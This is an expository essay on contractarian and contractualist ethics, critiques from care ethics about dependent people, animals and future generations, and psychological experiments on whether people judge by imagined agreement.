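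One principle would let well owners charge whatever desperate people will pay, while a stricter one would let them recover only their costs and a modest return. If the herder has to pay 25 goats, or even 15, he can't feed his family. Under the first principle, people with unreliable wells would also live in fear of being ruined this way. Under the stricter principle, the owner gives up some goats she can easily do without. His objection to the first principle is much stronger than hers to the stricter one, so she can't reasonably reject the stricter principle, and it would be wrong to charge him 25.

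His objection is stronger than hers because he would be so much worse off without the goats. The same number of goats is at stake for both of them, since every goat he loses is one that she gains. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Derek Parfit that being worse off can strengthen a person's reason for wanting a benefit. Gauthier's bargainers can't use this argument, because they have no way of comparing one person's gains with another's.

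A better reply for the owner is that if nobody could profit from a drought, people might stop digging deep wells, and herders would suffer. The test allows for this because we apply it by comparing what life would be like under each principle, so the modest return has to be large enough to make digging worthwhile. But the test doesn't fix an exact price. Scanlon accepts that applying principles takes judgement, and that some moral questions may have no determinate answer.

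Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, because whether one person's reasons are good enough to reject a principle depends on everyone else's reasons. He contrasts it with the theories of Gauthier and the philosopher Gerald Gaus. On Gaus's theory, a moral rule must give each person sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule at all. So if the owner thinks the herder doesn't deserve help, she can block a duty to help him. Scanlon asks how this respects the person whose need she dismisses.

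A principle can also fail the test without making anyone worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it gives that minority a pleasure and leaves everyone else no worse off than a complete ban would. The others can still reasonably reject the rule because it treats race as a ground for privilege.

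### How much justification demands

Comparing burdens in this way could make morality extremely demanding. In Parfit's example, giving White an organ would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think Grey is allowed to refuse, but White seems to have a stronger objection to that than Grey has to being required to donate.

Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only what happens to Grey and White in this one case. If people had to hand over organs whenever somebody else would benefit more, nobody could count on keeping their own. White couldn't count on keeping Grey's organ either, since another patient might gain even more from it. Scanlon thinks this probably weakens White's objection enough to let Grey refuse, though he allows that others may disagree.

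This is another explanation of why the doctor in Harman's example may not cut up one patient to save five, and it doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power. But it resembles a bargain, because anyone might turn out to be a donor or a recipient, so everyone has much the same reasons for wanting secure possession. In the drought, the owner is unlikely ever to need the herder's well, so the case for a low price depends much more on taking the herder's reasons as seriously as the owner's.

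### Why Rawls's parties look after themselves

Rawls also wants principles that people can justify to one another as equals. But in what he calls the original position, the mutually disinterested parties behind the veil of ignorance aren't trying to justify anything. Each tries to get as much as possible of what Rawls calls primary goods, things like liberty, opportunity and income that are useful whatever one's aims. The parties' mutual disinterest is part of a model and has to be read together with the veil. Rawls did not mean it as a description of human motives.

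The parties Rawls imagines don't know who they are, so each can protect himself only by protecting everyone he might turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as using self-interest behind a veil to represent fairness to all. Rawls could have imagined benevolent parties instead, but someone who cares about everyone still has to decide what to do when people's interests conflict.

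Suppose one of these parties has to choose a price for water without knowing whether he will be the owner or the herder. The two will have 229 goats between them whatever the price, so if he cares only about the average number of goats he can expect, he has no reason to prefer a low price. He will prefer a low price if he is especially worried about being unable to feed his family. Rawls thought the parties should be cautious in this way, because they don't know the odds and will have to live with the result.

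Scanlon has questioned whether the veil adequately represents interactive justification. One reason for doubt is Gauthier's objection that the veil replaces a conflict between people with a single chooser's gamble. If only one household in a thousand ever lost its well, a chooser who knew this might accept high prices as a good bet, but the herder who did lose his well would still have the same complaint.

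But sometimes it seems right to gamble. Suikkanen describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. The first vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanently paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of being unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Most people would choose the second, as would a self-interested chooser who valued an unharmed life highly enough. Scanlon's test appears to favour the first, because a child who would die young has a stronger objection than one who would have a paralysed leg.

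A contractualist could avoid this result by comparing the children's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Each child then has reason to prefer the second vaccine. The herder could still complain about high prices if he had always had a shallow well, because he never had much chance of profiting from a drought.

### The authority to make a demand

Stephen Darwall, another American philosopher, starts from people's standing to make complaints. He holds that people have a moral obligation to do something when others have the authority to demand it of them and to hold them to account if they don't.

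Darwall's best-known example is a man who is standing on your foot. You could make him sympathise with your pain, so that he moves because he wants it to stop. Anyone who could relieve the pain would have that reason to act, whoever had caused it. Or you could demand that he get off your foot, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority over your own foot and on his being answerable to you. Darwall calls reasons of this kind second-personal. A review of Nicholas Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes them as involving shared authority and mutual accountability.

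Authority in Darwall's sense is different from power. The well owner can make the herder pay 25 goats, much as a mugger can make someone hand over a wallet. Her power gives the herder a reason to pay, but it doesn't show that he owes her the goats. His authority to object is the same whether he has one other well to turn to or ten. Harman, by contrast, thinks the terms people owe one another partly reflect what each side could hold out for.

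Scanlon had used a related idea to defend free speech. As *Contractualism, Root and Branch* recounts, he argued that the state has only those powers that citizens could recognise "while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous rational agents". He thought such citizens could not let the state restrict expression to protect them from false beliefs.

### Guilt or annoyance

If Ben has the authority to demand that Ana take her turn at the cleaning, it makes sense for her to feel guilty when she skips it. Southwood argues that contractarians can't account for this guilt. Suppose Ana keeps to the rota only because it benefits her. She skips a turn, and Ben finds out and stops cleaning too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, contractarianism gives her reason at most to be angry or disappointed with herself for acting irrationally. She might feel the same after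 missing a cheap flight. If Ben never finds out and she ends up better off, it is hard to see why she should regret it at all.

This is known as the normativity objection. It concerns what Ana has reason to feel, so contractarians can't answer it just by pointing out that natural selection made people prone to guilt. Southwood's broader complaint, which Bocchiola (2015) quotes, is that Hobbesian theories give an "implausibly personal and partial" account of the moral point of view.

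The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that other people's concerns do enter Gauthier's theory, through the proviso and the bargaining. That explains why the rules protect Ben, but Ana's reason for following them is still her own advantage. The encyclopedia adds that Kant's theory seems open to the same objection, because it appeals to a person's own rationality. That may be right, but Scanlon's theory avoids the objection, since he thinks Ana should regret acting in a way she can't justify to Ben.

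Gauthier has a more promising answer in the last chapter of *Morals by agreement*, where he describes the "liberal individual". Living on mutually beneficial terms leads her to value cooperation itself. When she cheats Ben, she damages something she cares about, even if she suffers no other consequences. Gauthier doesn't want such attachments to make people easy to exploit. In 1984 he wrote that sociality becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to accept practices that would leave them worse off if they had no fellow-feeling.

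This is psychologically believable, since people often begin something because it is useful and come to love it. Jean Hampton doubted that people who valued cooperation only for its benefits could keep their agreements, so Gauthier may need people like the liberal individual anyway.

But the liberal individual can still ask Southwood's question, whether she has reason to feel guilty. Gauthier can tell her that people with her character tend to do well, and that guilt comes with that character. This explains why she feels guilty and shows that being prone to guilt is useful, just as it may be useful to fear all snakes, including the harmless ones. It doesn't show that she owed Ben anything. Gauthier's argument that an act is rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition had the same weakness.

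### What contractarians say in return

Contractarians can ask why Ben's complaint should count at all, since contractualists assume that similar reasons matter equally whoever has them. Scanlon concedes that this assumption gives his test a "moral character", but denies that it makes the test circular. Calling someone unreasonable for ignoring clear evidence isn't a moral claim, and he uses the word in a similar way for people who ignore the reasons against their position.

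According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Southwood charges more specifically that Scanlon has the explanation backwards, because a principle's immorality is what makes it reasonable to reject. Scanlon has an answer, at least in the drought case. The herder can object that his family will go hungry without saying anything about right and wrong, so the test can explain why it would be wrong to charge him 25 goats. But the test takes for granted that his family's hunger counts for as much as the owner's would, so the contractarians are right that equal standing is an assumption.

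Suikkanen describes a dilemma, which goes back to H. A. Prichard, about how to answer someone who asks why he should be moral. If we tell him to do the right thing because it is right, we assume the authority he is questioning. If we tell him it will benefit him, we give him the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon hopes to avoid both problems by describing a relationship that people have reason to value, in which each takes the other's objections seriously. Philippa Foot observed that people who are harmed suffer a further evil when they know that others have dismissed their sound objections. Philip Pettit adds that we find it hard to face someone to whom we can't justify what we have done.

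*A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson, 2007) quotes Scanlon's description of moral thinking as a search for principles that others could not reasonably reject "insofar as they too have this aim". If the well owner doesn't have that aim, Scanlon can say that she still has reason to adopt it, but she may be unmoved. He doesn't think anyone can find a deeper basis for such claims about reasons, which he calls "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" on which we must stand.

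James Lenman offers the indifferent person a more practical reason, which is that people who act justifiably win trust and can expect others to cooperate with them. This is a contractarian reason, however, and it works only when she needs their trust. If she owns the only well and doesn't need the herder's goodwill, it gives her little reason to lower the price. Contractarians therefore have an advantage in arguing with indifferent people only when those people benefit from being fair.

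Darwall tries to reach her through the demands she herself makes. Suppose the herder's son steals some of her water. If she tells him that he had no right to take it, she claims an authority over him that doesn't depend on her strength. Darwall thinks that anyone who makes such a demand treats the other person as someone who can understand it and hold himself to it, and so as someone with the same basic authority. She would then have to explain why the herder may not make demands on her. She can avoid this argument by only threatening people and never claiming that they owe her anything. But then, if a stronger neighbour seizes her well, she can't complain that he has wronged her.

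## Morality as care, and those who cannot bargain

Unlike the herder, who can tell the well owner what is wrong with her price, a newborn baby can't argue, make a promise, return a favour or threaten to leave, and she will die within days if nobody looks after her. Yet most people think her parents owe her more than they owe any business partner. Philosophers who base morality on care start from relationships like this one and regard agreements between independent adults as a special case.

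Their approach grew out of an argument in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral reasoning on a scale with impartial, universal principles at the top, and women tended to score lower than men. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan objected that he had built the scale from interviews with boys and men. When she interviewed women deciding whether to have an abortion, many asked who would be hurt and which relationships would suffer. Other researchers have questioned her methods and results, but the philosophical arguments don't depend on whether women and men reason differently.

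### Trust before contracts

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier defines trust as letting someone else look after something you care about, with some discretion over how to do it. The discretion is useful because you can't foresee everything, but it also gives the other person a chance to harm you and hide it. A contract reduces this danger by stating in advance what each side must do. Contracts therefore suit wary strangers of roughly equal power, who can each penalize the other for a breach.

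Even ordinary dealings between adults rely on more trust than a contract can express. When Baier lets a plumber into her basement, she counts on him not to plant explosives, though she would never think to put this in writing. Keeping promises also takes judgement. If a friend left his suddenly ill mother to cope alone because he had promised to help Baier move house, she would accept no more promises from him.

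A baby's trust can't come from an agreement. Baier thinks babies must be born with some trust, since a baby who feared her mother's milk was poisoned would starve. Children can then extend this trust to other people. It is much harder to see how adults who began by distrusting everyone, as in Hobbes's state of nature, would start to trust.

Parents' duty to care for their children does not depend on receiving care in old age, as it would if parenthood were a slow exchange. If a father learns that he will die within ten years, his young daughter will never be able to repay him, but as Baier points out, he has the same duty to look after her while he lives.

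A contractarian could look for the exchange among adults, who all benefit if the next generation grows up healthy and honest, and so might agree to make parents look after their children. This is probably part of why communities punish neglect. But on this account, the father owes his daughter's care to his neighbours, and they could release him from it if they wanted no more young people about. Most people would say that he would still wrong his daughter if he then neglected her.

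Baier also suggests why moral philosophers paid so much attention to contracts. The famous ones among them were mostly men who, as adults, had few dealings with women, and contracts mainly served traders and property owners. Wives, servants and slaves had little to promise and could seldom refuse the relationships that shaped their lives. This history is a good reason to check contractarianism against relationships that its inventors could ignore, but it doesn't refute the theory, which could be true whoever thought of it.

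In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) adds that contractarians must assume that breaking promises is wrong before they can reduce morality to keeping an agreement. This objection is fair against anyone who treats the social contract as a promise, but less so against Gauthier, who tried to show that keeping agreements is rational without assuming that it is right.

Baier doesn't think all trust is good. She asks whether a relationship would survive if each person knew what the other was relying on. A husband may trust his wife with the children because he knows she fears his anger, or she may keep his trust only by hiding what she does. Either arrangement would tend to break down once the other spouse found out. If they rely on each other's love for the children, knowing this would do no harm.

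One reader told Baier that her test was really a contract test. She replied that a contract states the services each party will provide, whereas her test asks about motives. She added that it applies even if the two people never agreed to anything and have very unequal power. But the test is hard to apply to a baby, who can't find out what her parents are relying on. An adult would have to ask what the baby would mind if she understood, and contractualists use much the same hypothetical reasoning.

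### The independent adult

Virginia Held complained in *Non-contractual Society* (1987) that contemporary society was "in the grip of contractual thinking". In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) attacks the assumption that people are independent individuals first and form relationships afterwards. Everyone begins life as a dependent child, and many adults look self-sufficient only because someone else looks after their children or their parents. She suggests trying to model social relations on a child and a "mothering person", who may be a man, instead of a buyer and a seller.

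The philosopher Ann Cudd objected that care is not "what most normal adults need or want from most others in society". That seems true of a bus passenger, who mainly wants the bus to arrive. Held replies that she offers the model as an imaginative exercise to correct a one-sided picture. Someone who is seriously ill may learn more by asking how she would want a loving carer to treat her than by asking what a fully independent person would choose. Good care, as Held describes it, avoids domination and helps people become more independent where they can.

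Held also worries that people who accept the contractual picture may come to behave as it describes. She cites studies in which economics students, after repeated exposure to models of self-interested people, became less cooperative than other students. Evidence like this is hard to interpret, because less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics. If the effect is real, it should trouble contractarians too, since they need people to keep agreements.

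Eva Kittay's work draws on her experience of looking after her daughter Sesha. According to The New York Review of Books, Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities and will never walk, talk or read. Other people have to wash, feed and dress her, and she needs companions who respond to her affection and delight. Kittay (1995) points out that everyone goes through at least one period of utter dependency, and that an accident or illness could bring another at any time. Dependent people often need a lasting relationship with a particular carer.

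Kittay is equally concerned about the carers. A woman who spends her days meeting someone else's needs has less time and money for her own, and the person she looks after can't do the same for her. Kittay argues that others should therefore support the carer. She calls this *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. It is a form of reciprocity, but the carer's support comes from someone other than the person she looks after.

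Under the Nash solution, caring for someone can leave a bargainer worse off. Suppose two parents have 10 units to divide, and each gets nothing if talks fail. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose their baby would also suffer if talks failed. The mother would find this as bad as losing 4 units, and the father wouldn't mind. Her fallback drops to −4, so the Nash solution gives her 3 units and him 7. She gets less because she cares more about the child. Gauthier's assumption of non-tuistic preferences doesn't protect her, because it excludes only concern for the other bargainers, and the baby isn't one of them.

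Care may also have come early in human evolution. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that human babies need so much food and attention, for so long, that mothers couldn't raise them alone. They had to let other people help, which favoured those who could judge one another's intentions. If she is right, some of the abilities people use to choose fair partners may have come from sharing childcare. Kittay infers that dependency is central to social life. But the helpers may have gained too, through shared genes or returned favours, so Hrdy's account is compatible with the theory that natural selection favoured cooperation because it benefited those who cooperated.

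### Benevolence without a relationship

Care ethics is most convincing about people who are already in one another's lives. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer addresses outsiders more directly. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total results for everyone it affects. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Singer argues that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, you also ought to give up comforts to save a child starving far away. The child's need gives you a reason to help, whether or not she could ever repay you. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them.

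Singer and the care theorists agree that a moral claim doesn't depend on being able to bargain, but for nearly opposite reasons. Held thinks that a child's claim on her own parents can be valid even when it conflicts with universal rules. Singer thinks that favouring one's own child needs an impartial justification, such as the fact that children do better when particular adults love them. They also differ over people like Sesha. Singer denies that being human in itself gives anyone a higher moral status, and he is willing to compare severely disabled people with animals of similar mental ability. Kittay rejects the comparison, partly because it leaves out such people's relationships.

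Contractarians can object that few people are as benevolent as Singer asks them to be. Hume denied that people feel any love of mankind "merely as such". Singer can answer that he is describing what people ought to do, whatever they feel. But this gives no reason that a person who cares about nobody would recognise, and Gauthier set out to persuade such a person.

### Who falls outside the terms

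Hume described what follows if justice depends on mutual advantage. He imagines rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. He says we couldn't call this a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality". He adds that men in many nations keep women in a similar slavery, though he thinks women's charm usually wins them a share in the men's rights. A woman whose charm failed would presumably have to rely on compassion. By the same reasoning, beings much stronger than us would owe us no justice either.

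Infants, severely disabled people and most animals are in much the same position as Hume's creatures. Future generations are in a worse one, because we can use up what they will need and they can do nothing to us. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Held quotes Peter Vallentyne's summary of the theory, in which such beings count only as far as the parties to the agreement care about them.

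In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theorists conflate who designs a society's principles with whom those principles are for. A child can inherit a house although she can't draw up a will, and Sesha could likewise have claims under principles she can't discuss. Nussbaum starts from what a creature needs to live with dignity, and lists capabilities, such as health, play and affiliation with others, that a society should secure for each person up to some minimum. This includes Sesha without any bargaining. But Nussbaum has to assume that people have reason to respect the dignity of those who can't benefit them, an assumption contractarians refuse to make.

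Rawls's theory has a similar gap. His parties don't know how able they are, but he assumes they represent people who can cooperate fully throughout their lives. Wolf (2023) argues in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice* that Rawls's use of Hume's conditions excludes people who need lifelong care. Rawls admitted the problem in a 2001 note, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Kittay’s critique of Rawls*, where he left open whether his theory can be extended to such cases or "must be rejected".

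In a 2007 article listed on PhilArchive, Cynthia Stark proposes extending Rawls's theory by dropping the assumption of full cooperation when the parties decide on a social minimum. The parties would then have to allow for being unable to cooperate themselves. *Dependency in Justice* (2010) recommends adding some of Kittay's revisions to Rawls's theory to support people who do care work, but argues that even her remaining proposals would not extend the theory to utterly dependent people.

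### Insurance, trust and other people's love

Contractarians who don't use a veil of ignorance need another way to include these groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 argument by Lawrence Becker that mutual advantage covers more disabled people than critics suppose. Many already contribute, and others would if society accommodated them. If a ramp costs 10 units and lets someone do work worth 30, everybody can gain. For people who can never contribute, Becker proposes an insurance scheme that guarantees a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it.

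Suppose lifelong care costs 50 units and one person in a hundred needs it. If nobody knows who it will be, each can insure for half a unit, and most cautious people would. But a healthy forty-year-old knows she wasn't born with Sesha's condition, so for her own sake she would prefer a cheaper scheme that covered only what could still happen to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the scheme needs everyone to accept equal premiums without knowing their own condition, and that it is hard to see how a contractarian could justify that. The woman might want cover for any children she has later, but then the scheme depends on her love for them. The scheme also can't protect animals, since nobody is at risk of becoming one.

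A contractualist could say that nobody can reasonably reject equal premiums. She would then have to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to every other kind of bad luck, unless she is willing to accept egalitarianism.

In *Justice through trust* (2005), Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that theorists have excluded disabled people by imagining the social contract as hostile bargaining. They point out that agreements work best when people trust each other, because they then spend less effort on enforcement. Someone who depends on others can help create this trust by setting aside her fear of neglect and staying hopeful, and Silvers and Francis count this as her contribution to the common good.

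The argument that dependent people contribute trust has some truth to it, since it is easier to look after a person who trusts you. But it also makes a dependent person's claim to care depend on her temperament. A woman who has become bitter after years of neglect contributes less trust, and surely has no weaker claim. The argument also seems to require people to decide to trust, which babies can't do, and future people can't trust us yet. A community could still gain trust by treating its weakest members well, because an onlooker may infer that it would treat him well if he fell ill, but this gives healthy people no reason to be kind when nobody is watching.

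Andrew Cohen argues that animals can come under the agreement. In his 2007 example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Once she agrees, Rosko has moral standing of his own, so if she hurts him, she wrongs both him and Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many contractarians don't allow the parties to have concerns of this kind, though on Gauthier's narrow definition Bob may love Rosko as long as he is indifferent to Jane.

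Suppose Rosko's safety is worth 3 units to Bob, and Jane would lose 1 by sparing Rosko. Bob can give her something worth 2 in return, and both are better off. If Jane runs a laboratory and would lose 5 units by sparing Rosko, Bob can't offer enough. In both cases, Rosko's suffering affects the result only through how much Bob minds it.

Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that Cohen makes an animal's standing depend on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs and ignore rats, or protect animals only when doing so requires little of them. Disabled people have reason to worry about this too. Kittay, in an article also called *The ethics of care*, observes that people with cognitive disabilities are often excluded even from friendships. An abandoned baby needs protection more than most people do, but she may have nobody to bargain for her.

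It is also unclear what would happen if Bob and Jane both grew tired of the arrangement. If they could cancel Rosko's protection by mutual consent, his standing depended on their agreement all along. If they couldn't, something other than their agreement must be protecting him.

Love gives future people only limited protection. We care about our grandchildren, and they will care about theirs, which may be enough to prevent harms that build up gradually. But such care does much less to prevent harm from poisonous waste that stays sealed for five hundred years and then leaks, because nobody who gains from burying the waste knows or loves anyone it will hurt.

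### Justice for some, care for everyone

A contractarian can grant all this and say that agreement covers only the part of morality called justice. Hume similarly held that the laws of humanity would protect his weak creatures even though justice did not. Scanlon also limits his theory to what people owe to one another, and allows that there are other moral reasons not to be cruel to animals.

If morality also includes looking after those who can't repay us, Gauthier has shown at most that a person who cares about nobody should keep fair terms with those who can. Care and bargaining are also hard to keep separate, because care uses up resources. If a hundred people together produce 1,000 units and have a duty to spend 50 of them on Sesha, they can bargain only over the remaining 950. If concern for Sesha can limit a bargain, contractarians need to explain why concern for the herder can't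 limit the price of water.

Dependent people could also lose from the division. We usually think of justice as something people can demand, while kindness is up to the giver. If Sesha's care is a matter of kindness, a government that stops paying for it may be unkind, but it doesn't violate her rights. Care theorists who accepted this would leave the language of rights to people who can bargain for themselves, who need it least.

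Held therefore thinks that both the home and public life need justice and care. Families need justice to prevent violence and divide the work fairly. States need to provide care as well as money, because an adult who grew up neglected may need another person's patient help more than a monthly payment. She had considered treating justice as a minimum and care as what goes beyond it, but gave this up partly because children have minimum needs for affection too. She now sees caring relations as the wider framework within which people should demand justice. She argues that families have often survived with much care and little justice, but that without care no child would live long enough to have rights.

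Care comes first in time, and people can't live without it, but they can't live without food either, and nobody thinks food is the deepest moral value. Held says care is also the more inclusive value, yet she concedes that the ethics of care may not have the resources to settle questions of justice. A nurse with one free hour and two patients may care about both and still not know how to divide the hour. In a custody case, Held would have the judge ask which parent has looked after the child and which parent the child trusts. This seems better than asking which parent has the stronger right. But the child may trust both, and then the parents will need terms they can both accept. Someone will also have to make sure the terms suit the child.

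## Whether people judge by what would be agreed

Most moral questions come up when the people involved can't negotiate. Suppose someone working late is hungry and knows that a colleague who has gone home keeps granola bars in her desk. He may decide whether to take one by asking himself what she would say if he could call her. If people often judge right and wrong this way, ordinary moral thinking is based on what people would agree to, even though they have rarely made an actual agreement.

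In *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that much of our moral thinking does work this way. Their ideal is the terms that rational bargainers would accept, but bargaining over every case would take far too much time and effort, so they think people use quicker, easier methods that come close to the same answers. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and brainpower. "Contractualism" here means any theory that bases morality on agreement, including Gauthier's as well as Scanlon's. Their theory is about how people think, but Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues (2025) have since proposed building similar reasoning into AI systems.

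### Rules and outcomes as shortcuts

People can save the effort of bargaining by imagining how the conversation would go, or by recalling what they settled in a similar case. They can also agree on terms that cover many cases. A couple may set a rule about actions, such as that he collects the children every Wednesday. Or they may come to an understanding, usually without discussing it, about how much weight each should give the other's needs. If she is stuck on the phone with a family emergency while he has a deadline, he can decide whether to fetch her dry cleaning by weighing how much it would help her against how much it would set him back.

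Psychologists have mostly treated following rules and counting outcomes as competing ways of thinking. In dilemmas about killing one person to save five, for instance, killing breaks a rule but saves more lives. Levine and colleagues think both ways of thinking are often shortcuts for finding terms that everyone affected would accept.

In a deliberately strange case from *When rules are over-ruled* (2024), by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, rules, outcomes and agreement can give different answers. A rich stranger offers Hank money to paint his neighbour's house blue. Hank has to answer at once and can't reach the neighbour. Suppose the stranger offers $10,000 and the neighbour would need $4,000 to be no worse off (both figures are invented).

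| How Hank decides | What he asks | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a rule | Does the house belong to someone else? | Refuse |
| Counting outcomes | Is the total gain larger than the total loss? | Accept, because $10,000 is more than $4,000 |
| Imagining an agreement | What terms would we both accept? | Accept, and pay the neighbour at least $4,000 |

The rule about property takes almost no thought to apply, and it usually gives the same answer as a bargain would, because few people want their house painted blue. It gives the wrong answer here because nobody had such strangers in mind when the rule developed. The theory predicts that people will look beyond a rule when a case is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they expect to do better by renegotiating.

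It also predicts that people will work out a rule's purpose and make exceptions that fit it. Customers in a coffee shop let someone go to the front if the barista gave him the wrong drink, but not if he is in a hurry, though he would save time by skipping the queue in either case. Levine and colleagues explain that the queue exists to share out the waiting, and the man with the wrong drink has already waited his share.

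Adding up outcomes can also favor a division that people would not agree to. Suppose Ana and Ben have ten tokens to divide, and each token is worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben. The total is largest, at $20, if Ben takes all ten, but Ana has no reason to accept that. The Nash solution gives them five each, which is worth $5 to Ana and $10 to Ben. Levine and colleagues expect most people to find this fairer, although the total is only $15.

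They still think that counting outcomes is a useful shortcut, because over many decisions, choosing the option with the largest total usually leaves most people better off. They add that how much weight people give others depends on their own role. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils first at work and his elderly parents first during the holidays. This is easier to explain if he has, in effect, agreed to look after the children during school hours than if he values each person's welfare by a fixed amount.

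### Painting the neighbour's house

For their first experiment, Levine and colleagues recruited 360 people online and told each about one offer to Hank. Five groups read about sums between $100 and $1 million, and a sixth group read that the stranger would kill Hank's son unless he complied. Participants judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house, and said how much Hank would owe the neighbour for each. Another 100 people estimated how much the stranger would have to pay an owner to agree to the same damage.

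Participants approved more often as the offer rose and less often as the damage got worse. If they had simply applied the rule about property, the size of the offer wouldn't have mattered. The agreement model predicts both effects, since a larger offer leaves more money to compensate the neighbour. Even so, about 60% of participants rejected every case they saw, and approval rarely exceeded 50% unless the son's life was at stake. The offer and the damage both still affected approval among the 123 people who didn't reject every case.

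If participants were only weighing outcomes, they would show the same pattern of approval, so the researchers also looked at how much participants thought Hank should pay the neighbour. Many said half the money, whatever the damage. When the offer was $10,000 or more, the other answers tended to rise with the compensation an owner would want. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, people often said Hank should hand over all of it. Levine and colleagues think the two men might have agreed to any of these terms, because the neighbour might settle for his costs or hold out for half.

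The Nash solution splits the gain equally after the damage is covered. With an offer of $10,000 and damage of $4,000, Hank should pay $7,000, leaving each of them $3,000 better off. If he pays half the offer, he gains $5,000 and the neighbour gains only $1,000. If he pays only for the damage, the neighbour gains nothing. With an offer of $1 million and the same damage, the Nash solution is $502,000, which is hard to tell from half the offer. So people who chose half regardless of the damage probably weren't calculating the Nash solution. They may have imagined a rougher bargain or applied familiar rules about sharing windfalls and paying for what you break.

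The second experiment tested whether concern for people's welfare could explain the payments. Hank picks Steve's name at random from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody mistakenly painted the wrong colour. If Hank should do as much good as possible, he should give the money to charity. If he should help people whose houses have changed colour, he has as much reason to help Carol as to help Steve.

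| What Hank should do | Share of 163 participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay only Steve | 42% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | 10% |
| Accept and pay only Carol | 0% |
| Accept and keep all the money | 4% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 2% |
| Refuse | 42% |

These answers are strong evidence that people did not judge by impartially adding up benefits. They are weaker evidence that people did not apply a rule that you must compensate those whose property you damage, since Hank painted Steve's house and had nothing to do with Carol's.

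The researchers then varied the neighbour's character. Some participants read that he was reasonable and would probably agree to a deal. Others read that he was unreasonable and very protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he thought he would gain. In a first run with 145 participants, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers repeated the study with 582 people, who were clearly more likely to favour accepting the money and sharing it when the neighbour was reasonable.

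Participants evidently cared about what this particular neighbour would say, whereas Scanlon's test would give his refusal less weight if he had no good reason for it. But participants didn't need to imagine any bargaining, because they knew from the story whether he would probably agree. They could have applied a rule against doing things to people's property that the owners would object to.

The cases are also fantastical, which helps stop people using ready-made answers but makes it less clear how they judge in everyday life. Le Pargneux (2021) tried to get closer to real behaviour by turning the dilemma into a game played for money. In three experiments with 2,764 people, he found decisions and moral judgements that fitted what people would agree to and that were hard to explain by rules or total benefits.

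### What if everybody did that?

People can imagine what one neighbour would accept, but they can't imagine negotiating with a whole town. Levine and colleagues suggest that in such cases people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, a method the researchers call universalisation. If the result would be bad, the others would presumably not agree to let one person do it.

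Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and three colleagues tested this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). In one of their stories, a fisherman wants to use a new, more effective hook. The lake can support a few of these hooks, but the fish will die out if many people use them. Nobody else is going to use one, so his hook will do no harm. The researchers varied how many of the other fishermen would like to use it.

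Suppose twenty people fish in the lake and it can support five of the new hooks (the numbers are invented). If only two people want to use one, both can. If fifteen do, they can't all use one, and the man who does takes something the others go without. Participants found his act less acceptable when many others wanted to do the same, even though its consequences were identical. Children gave similar answers.

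Someone who judged the act only by its own consequences would have no reason to distinguish these cases, and the village had made no rule for participants to apply. But universalisation need not involve agreement, since a utilitarian who asks which general rule would do the most good would also ban the hook when fifteen people wanted it. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people think about general policies than that they think about what others would accept.

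### Bargaining in fifteen societies

The ultimatum game provides a different kind of evidence, because the players divide real money. In experiments with students in rich countries, proposers often offer close to half, and responders often reject much smaller offers. If the players were purely self-interested, proposers would make tiny offers and responders would accept them.

To find out whether people elsewhere play the same way, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game and related games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People did not consistently behave as pure self-interest predicts in any of the societies.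 Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on working with people outside the family to make a living.

A large offer isn't necessarily generous, since the proposer may only fear a refusal. The Machiguenga responders almost always accepted low offers, much as self-interested players would. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, some responders turned down offers of more than half. The researchers linked this to local customs under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it.

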